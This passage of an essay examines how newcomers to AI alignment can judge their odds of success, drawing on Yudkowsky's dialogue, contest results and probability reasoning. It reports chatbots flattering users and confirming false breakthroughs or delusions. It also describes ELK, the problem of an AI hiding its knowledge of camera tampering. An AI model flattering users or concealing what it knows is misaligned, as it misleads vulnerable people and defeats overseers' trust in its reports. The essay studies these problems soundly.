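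This is a reason to be careful about what one tells the public, but it has little bearing on someone prepared to study a field. Another commenter on the chapter thought that even a careful layperson can't tell a crank from a visionary, because cranks can always produce arguments that take expertise to refute. The reply was that one can say "I can't tell whether this is right" without adding that the person making the claim couldn't possibly know. A senior researcher with no time to assess a newcomer's idea can say the same, which is more accurate than a slapdown.

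Readers also discussed how to respond when someone asks to see your hero license. One favored saying nothing, since a failed attempt harms nobody as long as the person hasn't conned anyone out of resources. Another pointed out that silence doesn't work with a potential funder, who has a fair reason to ask. A third suggested sincerely answering, "I might not be. I don't know." That reply makes no claim to status that anyone could dispute, and it is true of nearly everyone who starts on the hard problems of alignment.

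### The complaint against Yudkowsky

In June 2022 Yudkowsky published *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities*, a long and angry list of reasons to expect that advanced AI will kill everyone. Paul Christiano, a leading alignment researcher, replied with a list of agreements and disagreements. A mathematics graduate student who was moving into alignment commented on Christiano's reply that he had privately written his own list of disagreements when Yudkowsky's post came out. His list overlapped with Christiano's on eleven points.

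Yudkowsky asked, "Why privately?!" He wondered whether people were afraid to disagree with him until Christiano had, and said that anyone who thought they had solutions should talk.

The student gave his reasons for hesitating in order of importance. The first was that turning his notes into a proper post would take a lot of work. The second was that, without a known name, he feared readers would take him for "a self-impressed newcomer with a shallow understanding of the field", just when he needed a good reputation. He had also expected someone more established to write a better reply, which is what happened. He was generally anxious that his ideas might be dumb, and worried that he would sound angrier than he wanted to. The last reason, perhaps 1 percent of his hesitation, was that he was planning a course on decision theory at Harvard and had thought of inviting Yudkowsky to give a guest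 lecture.

The student's answer includes both of the emotions Yudkowsky describes. Concern about status is his second reason and anxiety is his fourth, but his first is ordinary reluctance to do a lot of work. He was evidently wrong to think that his views would add little, since an expert had independently reached many of the same ones. He is a single case, but his answer is a real newcomer's own account of why he kept quiet, which the dialogue lacks.

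Other commenters blamed Yudkowsky for people's reluctance to propose ideas. One told him that he had a blind spot about his position as a community leader. This commenter argued that when a man with his reputation tells people that their attempts are useless and that he is tired of critiquing them, most of them decide to keep quiet, even if they think they have a solution. Yudkowsky answered that people who held back seemed to expect hostility from others too. Another commenter replied that this happens when a leader sets an example of condescension, and said that they would never post their own questions on the site.

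One participant agreed that the problem was real but recommended a way around it. When he notices himself worrying about what Yudkowsky will think of him, he tells himself that it doesn't matter "whether he thinks I'm a fool". He treats Yudkowsky as a source of claims, including the claim that everyone else's ideas are awful, and checks each one. Someone objected that people do care about their reputation, and that a post disagreeing with Yudkowsky has to be much better than one agreeing with him to get a fair hearing. The first participant accepted that the incentives were bad, and said that his method helped him think for himself but did not fix the site.

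Not everyone found Yudkowsky intimidating. One self-described nobody would have asked him first for an opinion on a plan, because Yudkowsky so clearly wasn't trying to impress anyone. Another reader had posted a few half-formed ideas, which people mostly ignored. A third guessed that the usual reasons for not publishing mattered more than fear of important people. The discussion attracted people with strong feelings about the subject, so it can't show how many newcomers Yudkowsky discouraged.

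The student also objected to Yudkowsky's view, as he understood it, that people are unlikely to make progress on alignment unless they discovered for themselves that it was a problem. He called this insane, since nobody demands the same of people who work on climate change. Yudkowsky would presumably call it a prediction about ability. But Pat also claims to be making a prediction, and a newcomer who hears that they have already failed the test will find it hard to distinguish Yudkowsky's prediction from a demand for a hero license.

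The commenters made modest practical suggestions. One proposed a place on the site for ideas that probably wouldn't work, and someone soon opened a thread for half-baked ones. Another cited a book about avoiding disasters, which recommends that leaders schedule regular conversations with subordinates so that nobody has to find the courage to start one. This would help in alignment too, because the person with the least standing wouldn't have to make the first move.

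People were still arguing about Yudkowsky's manner in 2025, but by then he wanted his readers to support an international halt to the development of superintelligent AI, which he and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, call for in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). MIRI had already announced in early 2024 that it was putting policy and public communication ahead of research, because it thought alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time. A halt would leave the hard problems unsolved, so newcomers could still be useful and would have more time to work. But Yudkowsky no longer expects their research to prevent a catastrophe unless governments also halt development.

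## How a newcomer can estimate the chance of success, and where overconfidence enters

Someone who stops waiting for a hero license still has to judge whether an attempt is worth making. In the dialogue, the masked stranger tells Yudkowsky's character that by 2014 his Harry Potter story will have 15 million page views and more reviews than any of the 500,000 other Harry Potter stories on the main fan fiction site. The character puts his chance of doing at least that well at 10 percent. Pat puts it at 0.1 percent and thinks that is generous.

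### Ten percent or one in a thousand

The character estimates his chance of success by imagining bets. He would stake $1 on success to win $20, which is a good bet if the chance is above about 5 percent. He would start to feel nervous about staking $4 on failure to win $1, which is a good bet only if the chance of success is below 20 percent. So his odds against success lie between 20:1 and 4:1. He takes roughly the geometric mean, √(20 × 4) ≈ 9, and odds of 9:1 against equal a 10 percent chance.

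Pat counts rivals instead. He assumes that 90 percent of the stories are bad and 90 percent of the rest are uninspired, which leaves 5,000 serious competitors. Pat grants that Yudkowsky's character could reach the top tenth of those, making him one of 500, then doubles that number to 1,000 to allow for better stories on other sites.

Yudkowsky's character replies that he has read the most admired stories and can see how good they are, so he learns nothing more from the number of people writing them. This answer is reasonable for fiction but less useful in alignment, where a newcomer can read the best proposals without being able to tell whether they would work.

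Pat tries a second method. The character names what his success depends on, and Pat assigns the probabilities: 80 percent that he stays enthusiastic, 50 percent that he writes fast enough, 25 percent that the story is as good as he imagines, and 50 percent that he learns quickly enough. Multiplied together, these come to 5 percent, before accounting for how readers will react. That is much closer to the character's estimate of 10 percent than to Pat's own 0.1 percent. To get back to 0.1 percent, Pat would have to give readers only a 2 percent chance of liking the story if all four conditions were met.

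Yudkowsky still objects to multiplying the probabilities. The factors depend on one another, since a writer who stays enthusiastic will probably also write faster and learn more. If two things each have a 50 percent chance but always happen together, the chance of both is 50 percent, not 25. Also, not everything on the list has to go right. The story could win an audience early and still have a large impact if its author then slowed down.

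He also thinks the method is easy to abuse, because people tend to give a middling probability to whatever they are asked about. When experienced car mechanics are asked separately about a dead battery, a bad alternator and faulty spark plugs, their probabilities add up to more than the probability they give to "electrical system failures". A long enough list of requirements will therefore make almost any project look hopeless. If ten requirements each get a probability of 80 percent, the project's estimated chance of success is only 11 percent.

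These objections are weaker in alignment, where, as Yudkowsky's character tells Maude, an idea must satisfy many requirements at once. If a plan fails whenever any one of four assumptions is false, its author should estimate the probability of each assumption given that the earlier ones hold, then multiply the four estimates. The author should also check, for each assumption, whether the plan could still work if that assumption were false.

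### A success told afterward

The story did succeed. If someone had written down both forecasts in 2010, the outcome would favor the 10 percent forecast over Pat's by a factor of 100. But Yudkowsky invented Pat and wrote most of the dialogue after he knew the outcome. He also picked this project to write about. A fair test would include every project he had given similar odds, such as the nonfiction book his character is struggling to write in the same conversation.

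Pat points out that winning the lottery doesn't show that buying the ticket was a good idea. Yudkowsky answers that we know exactly how to calculate the odds of a lottery, but a surprising success elsewhere should make us doubt the method we used to judge it nearly impossible. He concedes, though, that people who hear of a prediction only afterward, as his readers do, may never be able to trust it as much as people who heard it beforehand.

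His character has other evidence. He once took a ten-question test, giving for each question a range that he was 90 percent sure contained the answer, and exactly one answer fell outside its range. This is consistent with good calibration, but the test is too short to be strong evidence. A perfectly calibrated person would miss exactly one question 39 percent of the time, and a person whose ranges contain the answer only 80 percent of the time would still miss exactly one 27 percent of the time.

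One reader thought Pat had overlooked the best evidence, that the character had already started writing and felt it was going well. The reader would doubt a physicist friend who thought they could probably solve a famous problem if they tried, but would take a claimed 10 percent chance much more seriously if the friend had a solution in mind and was making progress on the details. Progress should also count as evidence for a newcomer, provided they can tell real progress from the feeling of it.

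### Good ideas and untried ideas

A reader makes a more damaging criticism in a long comment under *Against Shooting Yourself in the Foot*, the book's conclusion. Yudkowsky explains why a field with bad incentives may leave good ideas untried. But people start out knowing only that an idea looks good, and most ideas that look good may be bad. Yudkowsky's analysis gives at best the probability that a good idea is untried, while a newcomer needs the probability that an untried idea is good.

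Bayes's rule connects the two. Let *g* be the share of promising-looking ideas that are good, *u* the chance that a good idea is still untried, and *v* the chance that a bad one is. Then

*P*(good | untried) = *gu* / (*gu* + (1 − *g*)*v*)

Suppose that 95 percent of bad ideas are untried in any field, and that 90 percent of good ideas are untried in an inadequate field but only 5 percent in an adequate one. With these invented figures, an untried idea has the following chance of being good:

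| Share of promising-looking ideas that are good | Inadequate field | Adequate field |
|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | 0.95 percent | 0.05 percent |
| 20 percent | 19 percent | 1.3 percent |

Yudkowsky is right that inadequacy matters, since an untried idea is many times more likely to be good in an inadequate field than in an adequate one. But even in an inadequate field, an untried idea is no more likely to be good than the average idea was before any were tried, unless the field tries bad ideas more readily than good ones. That may happen in alignment if funders prefer easy problems, but the gain is limited. If 1 percent of all ideas were good, and the field had tried half of the bad ones and only 5 percent of the good ones, 1.9 percent of the untried ideas would be good.

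The commenter adds that people already allow for neglect, and for their own strengths, when they decide that an idea looks good, so counting neglect again afterward would be a mistake. Yudkowsky's $600 of lights was a good purchase because the lights worked, but the commenter asks how he could have decided beforehand whether to buy them, and what he should have done if they had cost more.

Whether an idea is worth pursuing depends on how quickly one can test it. Suppose an idea has a 1 percent chance of being good, and a good idea would be worth 5,000 weeks of a researcher's time. Committing two years to it takes about 100 weeks and returns 50 on average. Now suppose that a one-week test passes 80 percent of good ideas and 10 percent of bad ones. An idea that passes has a 7.5 percent chance of being good. Someone who commits the two years only if the idea passes spends about 12 weeks on average,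 including the test, and gets back 40. The idea is therefore worth testing for a week, but worth two years of work only if it passes.

The commenter also repeats a suggestion that society finds neglected ideas the way venture capitalists find successful companies, by backing many attempts, most of which fail. Each attempt may then be a bad bet for the person making it but good for everyone else. The commenter thinks people can still choose to experiment as a form of altruism. This reasoning applies well to alignment, because nearly all the benefit of a solution would go to other people. A newcomer then has to consider how much they can give, as well as how likely they are to succeed.

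### How neglected alignment is now

Neglect was easy to show early in the field's history, but by 2026 people disagreed about whether alignment was still neglected. *PSA*, a LessWrong post from June of that year, warned that almost nobody was working on alignment, which it defined as figuring out how to align superintelligent systems. The exceptions it listed were the Alignment Research Center, parts of Google DeepMind, some scattered people at universities or working independently, and probably a new organization called Sequent. It classed most other safety researchers, such as those who evaluate models or work on policy, as helping indirectly. The 2023 essay *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* had made a similar complaint.

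A long reply estimated that "probably a few hundred people" were doing direct alignment work, counting research on how to supervise capable systems, how training generalizes to new situations, and what happens inside a model. It said the field was underrating methods that would work at any level of capability, but that dismissing incremental work was a huge mistake. The post then added the word "directly" to its title and called the original title unnecessarily provocative.

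Both counts can be right because they cover different work. A few hundred people study the internals of current models, and far fewer are looking for a method that works at any level of capability.

The reason a research area is neglected also matters to the estimate. One commenter thought theoretical work was in a slump because companies had built capable AI by trial and error, which made it hard to see where theory would fit. Another replied that the Alignment Research Center's theory is meant to apply to exactly these systems. If the first commenter is right, researchers may be avoiding theory because good ideas there are rare. But its neglect is no reason to expect less of it if they avoid it because results take too long.

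### How earlier newcomers did

A newcomer can estimate the starting share by looking at contests. In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center offered prizes for ways to get an AI system to report what it knows, a problem called eliciting latent knowledge, or ELK. In the standard example, a camera monitors a diamond. If an AI system knows that a thief has taken the diamond and tampered with the camera, it should say so rather than report what a person watching the video would believe.

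The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* (2022) reports 197 proposals. The Center awarded prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 to 32 of them, a 16 percent chance of a prize, and honorable mentions of $1,000 to another 24. The rate was similar in an earlier contest, whose four rounds drew 99 entries and rewarded 17 people, according to *2017-2019 AI Alignment Prize*.

But the chance of solving the problem is lower than 16 percent. A proposal generally won if it survived every counterexample the Center had listed so far, and the Center then described a new counterexample to each family of winners. One winner noticed that if a thief raises a fake picture in front of the camera slightly faster each time, an AI that merely imitates a human viewer will abruptly change its answer once the movement is too quick to see, and proposed penalizing abrupt changes when the world has hardly changed. The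 Center replied that the AI might store its knowledge as something like sentences, where inserting the word "not" is a tiny change that reverses the meaning.

The rate also measures the success of proposals, not of newcomers. The winners included people who already worked on alignment, such as Abram Demski of MIRI, and the rate leaves out anyone who gave up before submitting. Most entries explored approaches the Center had already considered. This is discouraging for someone who hopes to be original, but it means outsiders were reaching the same ideas as specialists. Trying the contest also took little time. One person spent 10 to 15 hours on the problem and, though doubtful of winning a prize, felt they understood why it was hard. *Consider trying the ELK contest (I am)* recommended entering even to people who would never work at the Center.

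Refine, an incubator run by the AI company Conjecture, had the more ambitious goal of producing researchers with radically different research programs of their own. Its organizer reports in *What I Learned Running Refine* (2022) that none of the five participants in the first cohort met that goal. Two were pursuing their own ideas, though not radically different ones, and a third was still developing one. A fourth had found a way to help the field grow, and the fifth wanted more training first.

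All five said that the program had helped them more than they would have been helped by what they would otherwise have done, and the organizer expected most of them to contribute something useful. He blamed the result partly on recruiting from effective altruist and rationalist websites, which brought in similar people. Five people are also too few to estimate a success rate. If each had a 20 percent chance of success, all five would still fail about a third of the time. A few months is also a short time to found a research program.

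*AFFINE*, a retrospective on a later seminar about aligning superintelligence, quotes one of the seminar's thirty participants, who was glad that nobody had asked for immediate output. Not asking for it may be the right way to approach such problems, but it leaves the next newcomer with no results to count when estimating their own chance of success.

### Breakthroughs confirmed by a chatbot

Since 2025, chatbots have been a new source of overconfidence for newcomers. *So You Think You've Awoken ChatGPT* (2025) describes users who believe that they and a chatbot have discovered a new framework for alignment, often involving evolution or recursion. It explains that companies train chatbots on people's ratings of their answers, which makes the models very good at working out what a user wants to hear. If someone writes like a serious researcher on the verge of a discovery, the chatbot responds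 the way people would respond to that researcher in a film.

By Bayes's rule, praise is evidence that an idea is good only if good ideas get it more often than bad ones. If a chatbot praises everything halfway coherent, its praise shouldn't change a 1 percent estimate that an idea is good. Asking it to be "brutally honest" doesn't help if it criticizes everything. Models have improved a great deal since that advice appeared, but a chatbot only slightly better at telling good ideas from bad would help only a little. If it approved of 60 percent of good ideas and 40 percent of bad ones, its approval would raise a 1 percent chance to 1.5 percent.

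In *Your LLM-assisted scientific breakthrough probably isn't real*, the LessWrong writer eggsyntax (2025) suggests an easy check. The user gives a written account of the idea to a different chatbot, with its memory turned off, and asks for a critical analysis without saying whose idea it is. Eggsyntax advises users to decide how much weight to give the answer before reading it, and to resist taking any criticism back to the first chatbot, which will probably explain it away. Ideas that survive still need a prediction that could turn out false and an experiment to test it.

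The warning is easy to dismiss. One person who had developed a theory with a chatbot's help half-decided that the warning didn't apply because the AI had only organized their reasoning, and they kept working. None of the experts they wrote to replied. In the dialogue, Yudkowsky's character says he can't convince Pat because he has private information about the book he is writing, and Pat answers that crackpots say the same. Someone whose evidence includes months of encouragement from a chatbot should give Pat's answer more weight than Yudkowsky does.

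At worst, the belief is part of an illness. *First Episode Mania with Delusions of Grandeur and Reference* (Østergaard, 2026) describes a student with no personal or family history of mental illness who became manic over eight weeks of intense ChatGPT use. He was convinced he had found a way to predict the stock market and so protect Europe from American tariffs, and ChatGPT kept confirming it. Seven months after leaving the hospital, he was well and working full-time. A single case can't show that the chatbot caused the mania, since people may also use chatbots more as they become manic.

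*Huge Study of Chats Between Delusional Users and AI Finds Alarming Patterns* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports on an analysis in which chatbots frequently reinforced such beliefs. The analysis covered only users who were already delusional, so it can't show how common the problem is. No one has counted how many chatbot-assisted ideas about alignment turned out to be good, either. Eggsyntax writes only that far more people have been fooled than have made real breakthroughs.

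### When other people bear the risk

A newcomer who is wrong about a theory mostly wastes their own time, but overconfidence is more dangerous in someone whose project could hurt others. One critic on LessWrong raised this concern about *heroic responsibility*, Yudkowsky's term for holding oneself responsible for outcomes, not just for doing one's part. The critic argued that this idea, or something like it, had helped set several companies racing to build superintelligent AI, each believing that it was saving the world. The critic called it irresponsible to spread an idea that weakens boards, courts and other checks on people, because most people can't reliably overcome their biases.

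Someone replied that the leaders of AI companies mostly want power and influence, which is different from taking responsibility. This person suggested James Watt as a better model because he changed the world by improving the steam engine, not by seeking office. Another defender said that Yudkowsky has always told people to follow ethical rules, no matter how high the stakes. The critic answered that Yudkowsky himself first proposed building an AI that would take over the world and make it safe. If even he misapplied the idea, his readers probably will too.

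The critic's worry doesn't depend on what motivated the companies' founders, which nobody in the exchange could show. Suppose ten groups could each launch a harmful project, and each has a 10 percent chance of wrongly judging it safe. If they judge independently, the chance that at least one goes ahead is 65 percent. Yudkowsky's advice to just try and see what happens therefore suits someone choosing a research topic, but a person considering a project that could be harmful should give other people's objections far more weight.

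### Betting on what can be checked

Yudkowsky opens *Against Shooting Yourself in the Foot* by predicting that someone will "horribly misuse" the book's advice, and says he considered ways to get printed copies only to underconfident people. He warns that a part of society can work badly and still be "far above an amateur's reach". He recommends talking to people who have tried to reform a broken system from within, to learn what went wrong. He admits he has no good, repeatable exercises for teaching the skill, which is one reason he worries.

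Yudkowsky's most practical advice is to bet on every question whose answer one will learn, even against one other person. When he found strange notes on his refrigerator's whiteboard, he gave 3:1 odds that they were about a computer game his partner was playing, then asked her and learned that he was right. Another time he gave 5:1 odds against two television characters sleeping together, and he was wrong. He tries to adjust a little after each result, and more after a bad miss.

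Hardly any questions about the hard problems of alignment resolve quickly. But a newcomer can bet on the steps along the way, such as whether an experienced researcher will find a fatal flaw in a plan within an hour, or whether the newcomer will still believe in the plan in three months. After twenty or thirty bets, they would have some idea whether they tend to be too hopeful. If they gave each of twenty plans a 10 percent chance of passing the hour's review, they should expect about two to pass. If none did, that would be mild evidence of overconfidence, since even someone whose 10 percent estimates were accurate would see all twenty fail 12 percent of the time.

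Such bets can't show how often a plan that survives criticism would work. The prizewinning proposals in the ELK contest had survived every counterexample on the Center's list, but the Center still found new ones.
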